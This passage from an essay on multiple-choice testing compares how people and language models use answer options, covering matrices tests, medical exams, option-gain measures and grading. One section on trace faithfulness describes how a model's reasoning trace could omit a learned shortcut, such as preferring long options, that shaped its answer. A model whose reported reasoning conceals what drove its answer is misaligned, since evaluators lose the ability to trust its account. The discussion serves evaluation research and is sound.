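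Becker, Schmitz and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices*, went further and removed the options from one of three versions of a matrices test. In that version, examinees assembled the missing figure on a computer. The other two versions had distractors built on different principles. Examinees also took tests of working memory and intelligence, and the version without distractors had the highest convergent validity.

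*Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (Koch, Spinath and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test. Below the grid are 20 graphic elements, such as lines and squares, and clicking on an element adds it to the answer or removes it. This allows 2²⁰ possible answers, or just over a million. An examinee can still reason about one rule at a time, but has no finished figures to reject.

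That number also points to a weakness in the experiment. Someone who guesses blindly among eight options is right one time in eight, whereas lucky guesses are extremely rare when there are a million possible answers. Removing the options therefore removes a source of random error as well as elimination, and less random error raises correlations with other tests. Suppose that matrices and an intelligence test reflect abilities that correlate at 0.8, and that the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. If the reliability of the matrices test rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the correlation between the scores should rise from

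0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.63

to

0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.72

even if nobody has ever eliminated an option. *Manipulate Me*, which also reports higher convergent validity without distractors, raises another possibility, that tests in this format cover a broader range of difficulty and so distinguish better among people at the extremes.

The format experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary options make matrices a poorer measure of reasoning, but weaker evidence that elimination is the reason. They are also compatible with both explanations of the low scores. People may eliminate options because they are stuck, and the marks they gain by doing so may still obscure the differences the test is meant to detect.

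Pallentin and colleagues kept the options but designed the distractors so that counting features would not reveal the answer. In the invented example, they would offer figures with every combination of right and wrong number, colour and shape, so each feature would appear in exactly four of the eight options. An examinee who found the colour rule could still eliminate half the options, but only by reasoning. The wrong answers become informative too, because someone who chooses three white triangles has evidently understood number and shape but missed the colour. The resulting test correlated at 0.81 with Raven's matrices and predicted school grades better than they did. The comparison did not include a version of the same items with ordinary distractors, so the improvement may have other causes.

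When people build the figure themselves, a computer can record more than the final answer. In *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, Weber, Krieger and colleagues (2023) logged every click as 198 students built figures this way. On one item with two rules, 119 students got both rules right, and almost all of them finished with one rule before starting on the other. Jumping between rules was more common among students who got only one rule right or neither. Clicks record the order in which people build an answer, but someone may have worked out the whole figure before touching the mouse.

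### Ruling out diagnoses

In a matrices test, eliminating options looks like a way to avoid the task, but doctors eliminate possibilities as part of their job. They list diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis) and look for findings that rule some out. The options in item (c), on the patient with growing weakness, resemble such a list, except that the examinee didn't write it and knows that it contains the right answer.

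In *Exploring examinee behaviours as validity evidence for multiple-choice question examinations*, Surry, Torre and Durning (2017) asked whether people answer multiple-choice questions the way doctors are thought to reason. Three medical students, five residents (doctors in specialist training) and six staff physicians answered 15 questions in timed sets of five. After each set, they described what they had been thinking. Much of what they described matched theories of clinical reasoning, including quick recognition and deliberate analysis, but they also described test-taking behaviour that seemed foreign to clinical practice. Surry and colleagues took the findings as some support for interpreting the scores as evidence of clinical reasoning, though the recollections of 14 people can provide only limited support.

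In *Exploring Clinical Reasoning Strategies and Test-Taking Behaviors*, Heist, Gonzalo and colleagues (2014) recorded what residents said as they worked through six items and compared it with their earlier scores on a national licensing exam. The two residents with high scores ruled out alternatives on 92% of the items, the six in the middle on 69%, and the four with low scores on 17%. The low scorers also failed to consider the correct option more often, and applied mistaken knowledge on nearly half the items.

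This is the reverse of the pattern in matrices, where elimination goes with low scores. But the 92% is only 11 items out of 12, all from the same two people, and another pair of high scorers might have behaved differently. The direction still makes sense, because people who know more medicine can reject more diseases. To rule out myasthenia gravis in item (c), for example, an examinee has to know how it differs from Guillain-Barré syndrome.

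Heist and colleagues nonetheless lean towards classing the behaviour as a test-taking strategy, because the list saves examinees from thinking of the diseases themselves. They have a point, since the residents settled on an answer before reading the options in fewer than one case in ten, and the high scorers never did. NBME's rule is that a person should be able to answer with the options covered, but these residents seldom seem to have worked that way. Heist and colleagues add, however, that an exam can be valid even if examinees behave differently from doctors in practice, and that weighing up their own list of diagnoses helps doctors get difficult cases right.

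Separating two ways of ruling out alternatives would help to settle the matter. After rejecting four diseases, one resident might check that the fifth explains all the findings, while another might choose it without checking because the correct answer is guaranteed to be listed. Heist and colleagues recorded both as ruling out alternatives, but a researcher could tell them apart by listening for a check on the last option.

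Eye tracking adds evidence from actual answers. Yaneva and colleagues at NBME recorded 26 final-year medical students answering 38 items, and 732 of the 988 answers were correct. They used a statistical model to predict whether each answer was right from 119 measures, nearly all of eye movement, and looked at which measures were most useful. Students tended to look at the options earlier and return to them more often before wrong answers than before right ones. They also tended to read the description of the patient carefully and choose more decisively before right answers.

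Yaneva and colleagues compared this with a simple account of diagnosis, in which a doctor gathers information, forms hypotheses and checks them against what is known about each disease. The successful students' behaviour was consistent with that account. If they had started with the options and worked backwards, the claim that the exam measures clinical reasoning would have been harder to defend. But it is unclear whether working from the options caused the errors. A student who has never heard of a disease can't form the right hypothesis and has little choice but to search the options for clues. The same ambiguity arises with matrices, and nobody has resolved it for this exam by changing the format.

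The findings from speech and gaze are easy to reconcile, since an examinee can read the case first and then carefully rule out each option. Frequent returns to the options and careful rejection of them may look alike on a recording, so it helps to use more than one method.

Another approach is to observe the target situation, or something close to it, as well as the test. Gray (2024), in *A mixed methods study to explore the process of clinical reasoning*, compared written questions with practical exams, in which students deal with a simulated patient. Students filled in the same ten-question form about their reasoning after one or the other, and their replies differed very little. In focus groups, however, 46 students described a clearer contrast than the form had shown. Gray concluded that their thinking was "answer driven" in the written questions and "plan driven" in the practical exams.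 If so, students' early ideas in a written exam are about which option is right, rather than about what to do next, as they are with a patient.

Scores can hide such differences too. In *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning task?*, Schauber, Hautz and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 54 students to diagnose six breathless patients by either writing a diagnosis or choosing one from a list of 20. On a case of pneumonia, 92% of the students who wrote a diagnosis and 93% of those who chose one were right. Across all the cases, however, the researchers concluded that the two formats were associated with different ways of processing the problem. Students could not order more tests once they had moved on to the diagnosis, so the researchers could time the two stages separately. But the list was the same for every case, so after the first patient the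 students who used it knew roughly what was on it and may have ordered tests with it in mind.

### Which direction is forward?

In *Visualizing cognitive processes in medical education*, Klutmann, Dietzsch and colleagues collected written explanations on a much larger scale. At the end of two family medicine exams in 2023, 210 German medical students answered extra multiple-choice questions and wrote down how they reached each answer. Six coders judged whether each explanation contained clinical reasoning and, if so, whether it ran forward or backward. On average across questions, 87% of answers involved clinical reasoning.

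Students who scored at or above the median reasoned both forward and backward more often. Their odds of reasoning forward were 3.3 times those of lower scorers, and their odds of reasoning backward were 2.7 times as high. The differences in percentages are smaller than a reader might assume from these odds ratios. If, for example, 75% of the lower scorers' answers showed forward reasoning, their odds would be 3 to 1. Multiplying by 3.3 gives the higher scorers odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%.

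In the usual terminology, which Heist and colleagues follow, forward reasoning goes from observations to a hypothesis, and backward reasoning starts with a hypothesis and works back to the observations. Klutmann and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. In their study, a student reasons forward by answering from the case and backward by drawing on the options.

However, they illustrate the distinction with an example from earlier work whose "forward" and "backward" labels seem to be swapped, going by the usual definitions. The statement that a man with raised blood sugar must have diabetes goes from an observation to a diagnosis, and the paper itself calls it data-driven, yet labels it backward. The statement that his blood sugar is raised because he has diabetes is labelled forward.

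The students' explanations fit the definition based on options. One student wrote that appendicitis needs prompt surgery, so the patient should fast. The coders labeled this explanation forward. Another wrote that none of the other answers would have been appropriate, and the coders labeled that one backward. So they probably sorted most explanations by whether the student relied on the options. But their written instructions also included the blood sugar example, and it is unclear how they labeled explanations that moved from a symptom to a disease.

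If the labels "forward" and "backward" were swapped, better students would still have reasoned more in both directions, but forward reasoning would no longer be the more common kind, and the suggestion that it is a mark of expertise would no longer hold. The coders also assigned a direction only to explanations they judged to be correct reasoning. Better students presumably write better explanations, so some of their advantage in both categories comes from how the coding worked.

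Students who relied on the options and gave a sound reason tended to be good students, which agrees with what Heist and colleagues found. This suggests that a tester deciding whether checking options is part of the skill should look at the quality of the reason rather than its direction. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, did this by comparing the written reasoning of 209 medical students with that of an expert panel. They then calculated how many of the answers that earned credit came from correct reasoning and how many of those that earned none came from faulty reasoning. A tester could do the same for any multiple-choice exam to learn how often examinees get marks for poor reasons.

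### What models write when the question is missing

A language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers, looks like a think-aloud report that the tester gets without extra effort. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed models only the answer options, without the question, and the models still picked the correct option more often than chance. Many researchers regard this as proof that a model exploits superficial cues, and Balepur and colleagues examined the traces to see whether they supported that view.

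They took 180 traces from ARC items shown without their questions. ARC is a benchmark of school science. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model, and included both right and wrong answers. One researcher read them and grouped their contents into five strategies. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently, and the two agreed 93% of the time.

| Strategy | What a trace might contain |
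|---|---|
| Recalling facts | One option is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Rabbits don't eat mice, so this food chain is wrong |
| Noticing patterns | Three of the four options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The options look like ways to get reliable results |
| Using shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur and colleagues judged only the last of these to be a shallow way of bypassing the item. In their view, the others use skills that the item was meant to test or that go beyond it. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in a correct answer. They also describe traces that don't support their own answer as a significant sign of failure, but that result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.067). On MMLU, a benchmark of mostly college-level subjects, no strategy predicted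 success or failure.

Guessing the question is the most interesting strategy. When the models did this on ARC items, their guess had the same meaning as the real question for 83% of the items they answered correctly, but only 9% of those they answered incorrectly. The models may have worked out the question from the options, as a person could from Canberra, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. They may also have seen the items during training, since ARC is public. None of the guesses repeated a question word for word, which makes simple copying unlikely but doesn't rule out a vaguer memory.

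A strategy that isn't shallow may still not be part of the construct, the skill that a test measures. Someone who infers that item (b) asks for the capital still has to know that the capital is Canberra, so the strategy does use relevant knowledge. But the inference is possible only because a test writer put those four cities together. Outside the test, people who want to know a capital ask for it. Reconstructing a question takes more than knowledge of geography, and if models differ in this ability, their scores on items without questions will differ for that reason too.

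Patterns are also hard to distinguish from shallow cues. Noticing that three options are non-renewable resources takes some knowledge of science, but choosing the fourth because it is the odd one out does not. The distinction depends largely on how the model uses the pattern, which a label for the whole trace can't capture.

Balepur and colleagues also examined traces from the same items with the question restored. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and noticed patterns, but they no longer guessed at the question because they could read it. They used shallow cues mostly as a final check, after solving the problem. On a question about a turtle, for instance, one trace included the observation that some of the speeds were too fast to be plausible. A model's behavior without the question is therefore only a rough guide to its behavior on an ordinary test.

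### Why a trace can mislead

All of this assumes that the traces are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model reached its answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways before relying on the traces.

They first compared each model's answers with and without a written trace. The models kept the same answer far more often than they would have by chance, so writing the trace did not change the task entirely. They then gave GPT-5 the traces and asked it to predict which option the model had chosen. GPT-5 was right more than 90% of the time, so the traces usually supported the answers.

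The third check was an experiment on 42 items that the models had answered correctly from the options alone. The researchers altered the options by duplicating the key, adding a synonym for it, adding a nonsensical option such as "banana", or making the key false. A model failed if it kept its answer and its trace did not mention the change. None of the three models ever failed.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. A model could pass the third check by switching to another answer without mentioning the change, so passing doesn't always mean that the trace showed what affected the answer. The changes were also conspicuous, such as a banana listed among the purposes of science, and a model that mentions one of them in its trace may still omit something less obvious.

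Suppose a model has learned in training that the longest option is often correct. This could make it more likely to choose the longest option and also affect which facts it writes down, so that the trace reads like ordinary recall and never mentions length. The model would still pass all three checks, because it would choose the same option with or without a trace, GPT-5 could easily predict its answer, and its trace would mention the banana. The way a model produces text doesn't guarantee that its trace will include every influence on its answer. Balepur and colleagues accept this and treat traces as "soft evidence", a source of hypotheses about what a model might be doing.

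An experiment can test such a hypothesis. One item asked about a reaction that gives off heat, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because, according to its trace, it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. The model then chose the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three had to do with heating or preserving food. The change of answer is better evidence than the trace alone that the odd-one-out cue had mattered. A tester could check for the imagined preference for long options by lengthening a distractor, but would have to suspect the preference first, because no trace would mention it.

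## Measuring how much a model's score depends on the options

Replacing the car engine with a gas stove showed how one model had used the options of one item. A tester can find out how much a whole score depends on the options by asking the same questions again without them.

### The same questions, asked three ways

The tester runs the test three times. In the first run, the model sees each question with its options and may reason before it picks one. In the second, it sees only the question and writes an answer, which the tester compares with the key. In the third, it reasons to an answer from the question alone, then sees the options and must pick one immediately. Every run starts a new conversation, so the model can't look back at options it saw in an earlier run.

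In the third run on item (a), the model has to search for a root of the cubic before it gets the options 1, 2, 4 and 6. It can pick 2 if it has already found that root, but if it has found nothing, it has to guess because it can't start substituting the options.

The difference between the first two runs shows how much the options add in total, and the third run shows when they help. If a model does much worse when the options come late than when they come early, it must have used the early options while it reasoned. If the timing makes no difference, the options help mainly when the model chooses its answer.

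### Option gain as a number

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, turn the first comparison into a measure called E. Let A_MC be the model's accuracy with k options and A_FT its accuracy without them. Then

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

The bracketed term is the model's lead over a blind guesser. The last term is the lead the model would be expected to have if it produced the answers it could without using the options and guessed the rest. With four options, a blind guesser gets a quarter of the questions right on average, so each answer the model can produce adds three-quarters of a mark to its lead.

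Suppose a model gets 90% right with four options and 60% without. Its lead over a guesser is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Production explains 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 of that, so E is 0.20. Rearranging the formula makes the result easier to read:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

The term in square brackets is the free-response score plus the expected gain from blind guessing, calculated the same way as the expected scores for Carla, Dan and Eve. The model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without options and would get 10 of the other 40 right by guessing, for an expected score of 70. It scored 90 with the options, so E, the option gain, is 20 points.

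If the same model scores 72% when it sees the options only after it has finished reasoning, then 2 of the 20 points come from choosing among the options, and the other 18 come from reasoning with the options in view.

A strong model has little room for option gain. Even with a perfect multiple-choice score, E can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k. With four options, that limit is 0.30 for a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without seeing the options, and less than 0.04 for one that answers 95%. A small E may therefore mean only that the model could already answer most of the questions without the options.

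Some researchers divide E by (k − 1)/k, which puts both scores on a scale where blind guessing scores zero. The same model then has a gap of 27 points instead of 20. Readers comparing figures from different papers need to check which version each one uses.

### Results from 27 models

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, using five configurations.

| Configuration | What the model receives |
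|---|---|
| Options from the start | The question and its options, then room to reason |
| No options | The question only |
| Late options | The question, room to reason, then the options |
| Options only | The options without the question |
| None of the above | A list in which "No other option is correct" replaces one option |

In the last configuration, the new option replaced the key in one out of every k questions and a distractor in the rest. The researchers combined this configuration with several of the others.

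Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options from the start than when they saw none. Lucky guesses can't explain the gap, because nearly every model beat its free-response score even after that score was raised to account for guessing. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, generally had a larger E than other models.

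Among the reasoning models, however, the three with the highest E were small, with fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so they differed mainly in how many answers they could produce without them, and those that produced more had less to gain from seeing the options. OpenAI's o3 produced 77% of the answers, so with four options per question, its E could not have exceeded 0.17.

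Most models beat chance when given only the options. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did so by 13 points, and every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model. Reasoning models don't have this advantage everywhere. On 400 legal questions in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 got 52% right from the options alone, while DeepSeek R1 reasoned at length about each list and got 23%, no better than chance.

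A model that scores well from the options alone may have worked out the missing question, so its score doesn't prove that the benchmark is full of shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counted a question as having a shortcut only if models answered it from the options and failed to infer the question itself. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

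The late-options configuration is hard to run because most reasoning models can't pick an option without reasoning again. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning switched off, so Raman and colleagues compared them with the ordinary models. They subtracted the score each model could get from the options alone, and counted a question as correct in the late condition if either the model's written answer or its choice of option was right. All but one model still did better with options from the start. Raman and colleagues conclude that a multiple-choice score remains a good guide to free-response performance if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options.

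The none-of-the-above option tested how much the models relied on the correct answer being listed. When reasoning models received a list with this option late, their accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than with ordinary options from the start. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose "No other option is correct" on only 58% of the questions where that was the right answer, and picked a wrong answer on the rest. It seldom chose that option when another was correct, so it wasn't simply overusing the new option.

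### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models still show the gap. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science, asking each one with four options and without. Without options, the model had to write a program that computed the answer. The table adds E and uses the paper's most lenient grading, which accepts any value within 20% of the answer key.

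| Model | With options | Without options | Topped up by guessing | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 71.4% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 64.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 59.4% | 0.29 |

Ran and colleagues checked several other explanations. Accepting errors of up to 20% instead of 5% raised the scores without options by only two to three points, so near misses were rare. On another set of problems, capable models did about equally well with a program and with ordinary written reasoning, so having to write a program did not make the task much harder.

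Wrong answer keys mattered more. The 670 problems came from 67 templates, 19 of which had defective keys. Across six models, the gap between scores with and without options was 20 to 39 points when these templates were included and 12 to 27 when they were excluded, on a scale where guessing scores zero. When the key is wrong, a model that computes the right value fails without options, but with options it may still pick the faulty key as the best answer available. Some of the apparent skill at choosing therefore came from mistakes in the test.

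*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) applied the late-options idea to agents that answer questions about videos. At each step, such an agent decides which part of the video to inspect next or whether to stop. Seeing the options at the start might steer the whole search. The researchers had each agent search without the options and saved the search, then revealed the options and resumed it from the halfway point or the last step.

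Across three agents and six benchmarks, revealing the options only at the last step lowered scores by at most 3.4 points compared with showing them from the start. The agents had evidently gathered nearly all the evidence they needed without knowing the options. This differs from the result for Raman and colleagues' models, perhaps because a model can substitute a list of numbers into an equation, whereas an agent has to watch the video in any case.

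Piercy and colleagues regard a score as a faithful measure of what the agent saw when the options are shown only at the last step. Showing them that late does prevent the agent from using them to guide its search. But the agent can still compare four or five candidates with its notes and eliminate those that don't fit, so the score still measures how well it chooses among options.

E can also be negative. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better without options on HiToM, a benchmark about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. When given options, the models often stopped deducing step by step and looked for reasons to support one option or another. Qwen3-8B without reasoning showed the usual pattern, scoring 56% with options and 51% without them.

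Bad distractors can lower E too. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the keyed answer is "zero". According to *BenchMarker*, a language model that wrote extra distractors for the benchmark added "does not change". Models split between the two correct answers, and those that pick "does not change" lose a mark they might have earned by writing the answer.

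### What else the gap contains

E is the total effect of showing the options, and skill at judging candidates is only one part of it.

Part of the difference between a model's scores with and without options arises because some questions are less clear without them. Physicians in the experiment by Mee and colleagues set aside 29 of 100 medical items for this reason. Without a list of years to choose from, a model asked when the First World War ended might write "on 11 November", which is true but doesn't match the key, 1918. A tester can remove much of this effect by asking "In what year?" in both versions.

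Strict grading widens the gap in a similar way. Without the options, any root of the cubic correctly answers item (a), so 5 is as correct as 2, but a grader that accepts only the key will mark 5 wrong. Raman and colleagues graded numbers with a program that rounds the key to as many decimal places as the model has given and then requires an exact match. If the key is 3.14 and the model writes 3.1416, it gets no credit, though it would have picked 3.14 from a list of options.

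The method of grading written answers can matter more than the options themselves. On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, one of the agents that Piercy and colleagues tested chose the correct option 81% of the time. When it wrote its answers instead, one language model judged 18% of them correct and another 24%. When a model matched each written answer to the closest option, the score was 73%. Most of the answers were evidently close enough to the key to distinguish it from the wrong options, but not complete or exact enough for a judge to mark them correct. The gain from seeing the options is therefore 57 or 63 points with the judges and 8 points with matching, and a tester who reports only one of these figures may not notice how much the gain depends on the grading method.

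Options can also reveal that a model has made a mistake. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Chandak and colleagues show that Google's Gemma 3, when given no options, answered 2.89 joules per kelvin, the change for the gas alone. The ten options don't include 2.89, so a model that calculates it from the multiple-choice version has evidence of a mistake.

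If a model's answer isn't listed, it might reread the question, notice the word "total" and arrive at 0. It might instead pick the closest option, 3.2, and be wrong, or pick 0 because that is the only option without a unit. Chandak and colleagues found that models typically solve a question first and, if their answer isn't listed, either try again or go through the options one by one.

A model can get a question right by picking the option closest to its own wrong answer. Ran and colleagues saw models repeat the same wrong value they had computed without options and then choose the nearest one listed, sometimes after stating that their own value was missing. Raman and colleagues found that choosing the closest option explained about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without, so more than three-quarters need another explanation. The share was much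 higher for some other models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

The nitrogen question shows why we can't use E to decide whether using the options is legitimate. A model that rereads the question and corrects its physics adds as much to E as one that notices the missing unit. Raman and colleagues call E "exploitation", but they calculate it only from scores and the number of options, without considering how the model used the options or what the test is for. If a model gained from the options by substituting them into cubics, its score would overstate its ability to factorise but not its knowledge of what a root is.

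A low E doesn't show that a test measures the intended skill either. A model might use shallow cues to answer questions it could also have solved properly, and its score would be the same with and without options. Gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others where the model chose a distractor but could have produced the right answer without options.

### Questions that need their options

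The comparison works only for questions that make sense without their options. "Which of the following statements is true?" can't be answered once the statements are removed, and a tester who includes such questions will count them as evidence that the model can't produce answers on its own.

Chandak and colleagues found that many benchmark questions fail this requirement. They had a language model rate whether each of about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions could be asked without its options, and about 5,500 passed. Two of the researchers then checked 800 of these by hand and kept 493 that both considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 126 of 198 remained after filtering.

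Mathematics and the sciences kept most of their questions, which tend to have one definite answer, while law, history and psychology lost a larger share. An option gain measured on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's score in law.

Raman and colleagues used a simpler filter. They removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or ended mid-sentence, which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. A phrase search misses questions that read well but have many defensible answers. They also dropped questions whose answer keys their grading program could not handle, but a vague question can still have a gradable key.

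Filtering can change the conclusion. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions with and without options, and the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them. Every model lost between about 24 and 40 points, and two models specialised in medicine lost the most. With four options, guessing at random on the missed questions would raise 50.9% to 63.2%. That is 19.1 points below the score with options, so E is about 0.19.

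But they asked every question with and without options, including those that depend on their options. Suppose that 29% of the questions were as unclear as the ones the physicians set aside, and that the models missed all of these without the options. Their score on the rest would then be 72%, and most of the gain from having options would disappear. That assumption is extreme, because a model will sometimes guess what a vague question means. Still, the averages don't show how much of the drop comes from lost clarity.

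A tester can study elimination on these questions without removing the options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pool the options from several questions about the same passage into one list, and the model must match each question to its answer. With five questions and 20 options, ruling out three wrong options leaves 17, whereas in an ordinary four-option question it would leave only the correct answer. They call the difference between the ordinary score and the pooled score the elimination credit.

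On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the credit ranged from 3 points for the strongest model to 24 for the weakest. Some of that credit is luck, because a random guess is right one time in four on the ordinary test and about one time in 20 with the pool. If the weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, the longer list alone would account for about 8 of its 24 points.

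The length of the list alone did not lower the text models' scores on QuALITY. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the pool with unrelated answers instead of the original distractors, every text model scored at least as well as it had on the ordinary test. But the correct answer is always in the pool, so this comparison measures how well a model recognises an answer among more options, not whether it can produce one.

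### Agreement on individual questions

Two testing methods can give a model the same average score while marking different questions correct. Chandak and colleagues examined this with Qwen2.5-7B's written answers to the hardest problems in MATH, which a rule-based program can grade reliably. For each problem, they compared the program's grade with the results of other ways of testing the model.

They measured agreement with Scott's π, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

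π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of problems on which the two verdicts agree. P_e is the share expected by chance, m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the two pass rates. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose that correct grading passes 50 of 100 answers, multiple choice gives the model 80 marks, and the two verdicts agree on 66 problems. The average pass rate is 0.65, so P_e is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and

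π = (0.66 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.25

Agreement on two-thirds of the problems sounds respectable, but more than half the problems would have agreed by chance.

| Way of testing the model | Agreement with correct grading (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Verifying each option separately | 0.43 |
| A large model judges the written answer without the key | 0.72 |
| A small model matches the written answer to the key | 0.97 |

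In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with correct grading, it gave the model credit for a problem the model had got wrong when it had to write its own answer. As a judge, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that had the answer key did better than DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but did not have the key. The smaller model did better because it only had to check whether two answers were equivalent, without solving the problem.

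The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matching model grades the same written answer as the rule-based program, whereas a multiple-choice test makes Qwen2.5-7B attempt the problem again. A model that solves half of such problems may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which would lower π even if the options gave no help. Comparing two separate free-response attempts would show how much of the disagreement comes from this random variation. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since random variation would produce about as many wrongly lost marks as wrongly gained ones, and 85% of the disagreements were wrongly gained marks.

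Chandak and colleagues also graded about 800 answers by hand on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can decide whether a written answer is right. Recent models given the answer key agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scoring again agreed with the human grader much less.

### When the ranking changes

Unequal option gains can reorder models, as they reordered Carla and Dan. Solving the formula for the multiple-choice score shows how unequal the gains have to be:

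A_MC = A_FT × (k − 1)/k + 1/k + E

With four options, a lead of 8 points in free response becomes a lead of 6 points in multiple choice if both models have the same E. The trailing model will overtake the other in multiple choice if its E is more than 6 points larger.

In Ran and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points when both had to compute the answers, but led by 8 points when both were given options. A research group that chose between them by multiple-choice score would pick the model that is worse at computing answers.

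Nananukul and Kejriwal found that developers' larger models led their smaller ones by 13.4 points without options and 10.1 with them. They correctly conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones. But blind guessing among four options would by itself shrink the lead to three-quarters of 13.4, or 10.05 points, which is almost exactly what they found. The larger and smaller models therefore had, on average, the same option gain.

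*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found that answer options helped weak models most. Even when written answers were scored by the most favourable of three graders, models did better with options, by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. A pattern like this narrows the differences between models' scores but doesn't necessarily change their ranking. The gap also varied by language, reaching 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic.

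Chandak and colleagues compared models' rankings on multiple-choice and written answers, using the MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions that can be answered without options. Several models' ranks changed by a statistically significant amount. When models had to write their answers, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Some of OpenAI's smaller models rose, possibly because OpenAI had tuned them for conversation rather than multiple-choice benchmarks.

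Some changes in model rankings after the options are removed don't deserve attention because the scores are too close. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL scored highest of five models on a set of questions about images when given options (87%) and lowest without them (30%). But all five scores without options lay between 30% and 35%, so slightly stricter or looser grading could change the order.

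## Applying the same standard to people and AI systems

USMLE's *Multiple-Choice Questions*, an official guide to the United States Medical Licensing Examination, suggests that medical students think of an answer and look for it in the list, or else eliminate the clearly incorrect options and pick the best of the rest. Students who take the SAT, a college admissions test, get an on-screen "Option Eliminator" for crossing out answers, according to College Board's *Bluebook Testing Tools*.

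When language models use the options in similar ways, researchers often call this a fault. Raman and colleagues say models "exploit" both elimination and statistical quirks in the wording of the options, and contrast this with "genuine problem solving". Chandak and colleagues use the word "shortcuts". Balepur and colleagues object to such language and compare a model that discards false options to a student who guesses from partial knowledge. They had told their models to use "any strategy necessary", so a model that eliminated options was only following instructions.

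Examiners have no more reason to reward students than models for exploiting clues in the answer options, even though some guides teach students to do so. People who advise students want them to get marks, whether or not the marks reflect knowledge. Duke University's *Multiple Choice Test Tips* tells students to look for overstatements and bad grammar in the options. StatPearls' *How Do You Pick The Best Answers On The USMLE® and COMLEX®?*, aimed at medical students, recommends the longest answer and the option that shares elements with the others. NBME's item writers try to remove clues like these. Counting shared elements is also the shortcut that lets people solve a matrix without looking at the grid.

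Other advice comes closer to what examiners want. Case Western Reserve University's *Test Taking Strategies for Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) tells students to cover the answers while they read the question. LSU Health New Orleans tells medical students to predict the answer first and to start eliminating options only if their prediction isn't listed. Raman and colleagues' late-options test requires a model to predict the answer before it sees the options and is meant to prevent it from eliminating options afterwards.

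The fair comparison is therefore between a student and a model that both use knowledge of the subject to rule out options. Some reasons for judging even these two differently are better than others.

### When the same score means different things

A test score supports a conclusion about an untested ability only if that ability correlates with the tested one among the examinees. People's scores on questions with answer options correlate strongly with their scores on questions without them, probably in large part because the same lessons improve both. Developers train models in ways that no student learns, so the correlation among students is weak evidence that the two scores correlate among models.

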